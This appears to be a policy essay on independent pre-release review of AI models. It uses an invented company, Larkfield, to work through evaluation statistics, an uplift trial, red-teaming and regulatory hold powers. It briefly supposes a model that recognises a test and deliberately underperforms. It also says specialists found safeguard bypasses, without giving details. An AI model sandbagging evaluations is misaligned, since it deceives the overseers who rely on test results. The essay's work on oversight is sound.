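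American law makes it harder to protect reviewers from dismissal. The Supreme Court upheld the appointments of the preventive services task force, whose recommendations bound insurers, partly because the health secretary could dismiss its members. A reviewer whose advice binds nobody probably has a better case for protection. This is another reason to attach consequences to the developer's reply rather than to the reviewer's verdict.

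The Federation of American Scientists proposes a different way to make assessment independent. It objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the hacking standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres work almost entirely for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision.

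The second proposal is that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. At present a company that runs critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, cannot find out what would qualify it for early access to a new model.

Both changes would improve the order, which is voluntary and covers only hacking. The research centres are largely independent of AI companies, but they depend on the government for almost all their work. The American testing centre lost its director and stopped publishing its assessments under pressure from the US government, without any AI company having to intervene. Assessors who depend on defence contracts would need a legal right to publish, which the Federation's two proposals do not include.

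### One review, from submission to re-review

Suppose a country has adopted this design and requires companies to submit models 45 days before release. Larkfield submits a general-purpose model on day 1. It plans to sell access to the model from day 46 and to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, three months later, which would let anyone download and run it. The company and all results in this example are invented.

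On day 4 the review office publishes its scope, which covers three questions. Can the model take over a simulated company network by itself? Does it help beginners plan dangerous laboratory work more than the tools they already have do? How easily can people get past its safeguards? The scope also lists effects on jobs, long-term dependence on the chatbot, and performance in minority languages as topics the office will not assess.

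The office first gives the model ten attempts at the network, with the safeguards off and 20 hours for each attempt. All ten fail. That sounds reassuring until the office works out what success rate would still be compatible with ten failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

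upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten failed attempts, this limit is about 26%, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts could fail ten times in a row by chance. The office therefore runs 90 more attempts, which also fail, and the limit falls to about 3%. The table uses a cost of $168 an attempt, the median for the cheaper model in AISI's December hacking test.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate still plausible | Cost at $168 an attempt |
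|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 |
| 30 | 10% | $5,040 |
| 100 | 3% | $16,800 |
| 300 | 1% | $50,400 |

More attempts lower the limit but never bring it to zero. If the true success rate is at the upper limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the office did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The office therefore needs to make many more attempts than it expects an attacker to make, which may be impossible if the attacker is well funded.

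The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model performs as well as it can. If the office gave the model poor tools, all 100 attempts could fail for the same reason. If the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, the calculation would not measure its ability. So the office reports that this version had no successes in 100 attempts on this network, with these tools and 20 hours per attempt, and that a true success rate of up to 3% remains plausible, without claiming that the model cannot take over a network.

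For the laboratory question, the office recruits 80 people without scientific training and asks them to plan a harmless procedure that shares steps with a dangerous one. Half use Larkfield's new model, and the other half use a search engine and last year's model, because that is what beginners have now. Twelve of the 40 people with the new model produce a workable plan, compared with eight of the other 40.

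The success rate was 30% with the model and 20% without it, a difference of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40), or about 0.096, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points lower to 29 points higher. Larkfield could truthfully say that the trial found no significant effect, and a newspaper that the model raised the success rate by half. The office reports the question as unresolved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, it would need about 290 people in each group, more than it can recruit in time.

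Meanwhile five specialists spend 20 hours each trying to get past the safeguards. Two find methods that work on most forbidden requests. Larkfield blocks both methods, and a retest on day 33 confirms that they no longer work. The office reports the hours spent and does not call the safeguards secure, since far more people will look for ways around them after release.

Larkfield sees the draft and may correct factual errors. On day 36 the office sends its findings to the company and the ministry, with three recommendations:

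1. Keep the two methods blocked, and test for close variants of them before release.
2. Do not publish the weights until a trial with 580 people is complete.
3. Tell the office before giving the model more time, more tools or more freedom to act.

Larkfield replies on day 41. It agrees to test for the variants and to report changes, but refuses to wait for the larger trial, arguing that rival models with similar abilities are already available to download. The office adds a note that the rivals have not been through a comparable trial, so nobody knows whether their abilities are similar. On day 46 Larkfield begins selling access, and the office publishes the report, the reply and the note.

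The advice has worked only partly. Larkfield fixed a weakness that was easy to fix but rejected the recommendation that would have meant giving up a planned product. In response to the refusal, the health ministry allows hospitals to use the version that runs on Larkfield's computers but not the downloadable one, and an insurer raises its prices for firms that plan to run the model themselves.

On day 110 Larkfield announces that the model will be able to work on one task for 100 hours instead of 20. The office had listed longer working time as a review trigger, so it repeats only the network test. This time the model succeeds in six of 40 attempts, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. The earlier result was correct for the earlier set-up but does not apply to the version customers are about to receive. The office marks its old finding as lapsed and publishes the new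 one ten days later.

Larkfield must reply again, this time defending the publication of weights for a model that takes over this network in about one attempt in seven. It may publish them anyway, even if the office has done everything the design requires. Anyone who downloads the model could then run it for 100 hours and strip out the safeguards.

### False reassurance, capture and delay

People may take "reviewed" to mean "safe". The law could forbid developers from using a review in advertising, and the office could put the upper limit in the headline of its findings instead of the number of successes. Neither would stop a newspaper from reporting that a model had passed. A short, unreliable review could even be worse than none if it made otherwise careful buyers less careful. This is a good reason to report weak tests as unresolved, as the office did with the laboratory trial.

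Capture is harder to deal with. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and they employ many of the people who know how to test them. The reviewer's staff will have worked for those companies or hope to. Compulsory submission and a levy remove the most direct pressure, because the reviewer no longer needs the developer's permission or its fee. Rules on financial interests and a waiting period before staff join a developer would also help, though they would make it harder to recruit. The reviewer could still come to share the developers' view of which risks matter. Publishing the list of questions it left out gives outsiders a way to object.

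The complaint about delay has a fair basis in nuclear power. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) recommended changing the scope and depth of the reactor committee's reviews well before the executive order. The sponsor of the House bill wants to stop requiring the committee to review every application so that it has time for new designs, according to the Office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger's *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors* (2026). The office's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* warns of a "procedural bottleneck". A full committee review probably adds little when a company applies to build a tenth copy of an approved reactor.

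The NRC estimates that its new rule will save about $390,000 a year, according to The Vanguard USA. The savings look small, but they aren't the only consideration, because an idle reactor can cost its owner far more than the committee's time. Even so, a two-day check for minor updates would address the complaint about repetition without letting the regulator choose what its advisers see.

A 45-day delay matters for an AI model because customers wait for something useful and a rival abroad may release first. The reviewer could do much of its work while the developer finishes its own tests, and the volunteer trial could begin on an earlier version. The reviewer would also have to meet its deadlines, and the developer would be free to release once time ran out, even if the review was unfinished. This would protect developers from endless review, but a reviewer without enough staff would let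 models through half-examined.

### Approval power for harm that cannot be undone

*Certified Safe* argues for going beyond advice. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before FDA inspectors recovered the last 234 gallons. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

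The FDA could send inspectors to collect the remaining bottles, but nobody can collect a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or reverse an epidemic that somebody started with its help. Stelling and colleagues write that other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that some harms from AI could be too large or permanent for that. Of all the conditions, the ability to notice and undo harm is the one that a better-designed advisory body would help with least.

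*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme modelled on how American regulators certify aircraft. A company would need permission before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. After training, the regulator would check the results. The company could sell the model only if it met every requirement, and only under the conditions in its certificate. Belfield proposes a more gradual path, in which companies would first share their test results, then independent bodies would run the tests, and eventually regulators might decide whether to allow a release.

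*Certified Safe* acknowledges several difficulties. Companies might use a model internally without permission. Regulators would need a complete list of what makes a model ready for release and reliable experiments to test each item, and neither exists yet. Computing power is an imperfect guide to which models are dangerous, and the process could slow American companies down.

A 3% upper limit on the success rate is far too high when a success could cause a catastrophe. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success. A regulator with approval power would face the same problem as an adviser, and would have to rely on other evidence, such as who can use the model, how closely the developer watches its use, and whether its training data included dangerous information.

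Approval power would still matter when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer would have to wait until it could show that the answer to a question was good enough, whereas under an advisory system it can release the model with the question unresolved, as Larkfield did. The advisory rule seems better for most questions, because delay also has downsides and mistakes can be corrected. For a few, such as whether a model would help a beginner start an epidemic, waiting is safer, even if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

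A middle course would give an accountable regulator a limited power to hold a release. The 1938 law worked somewhat like this, since the FDA had only 60 days to block a drug. The advisory reviewer would report a specific, irreversible danger, and the regulator would have a short, fixed period to stop the release or publish its reasons for allowing it. The regulator should also be able to stop the publication of a model's weights when dangerous findings about the model are unresolved. The reviewer would remain an adviser, as the reactor committee is to the NRC, and a minister who disliked a hold would have to argue with the regulator who imposed it.

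A regulator could overuse holds, because officials get more blame for an epidemic than for delaying a useful model. Holds should therefore expire unless the regulator renews them and publishes new reasons. They would also apply only within the regulator's own country, so a hold on Larkfield's weights would not stop a company in another country from publishing a similar model the following month.
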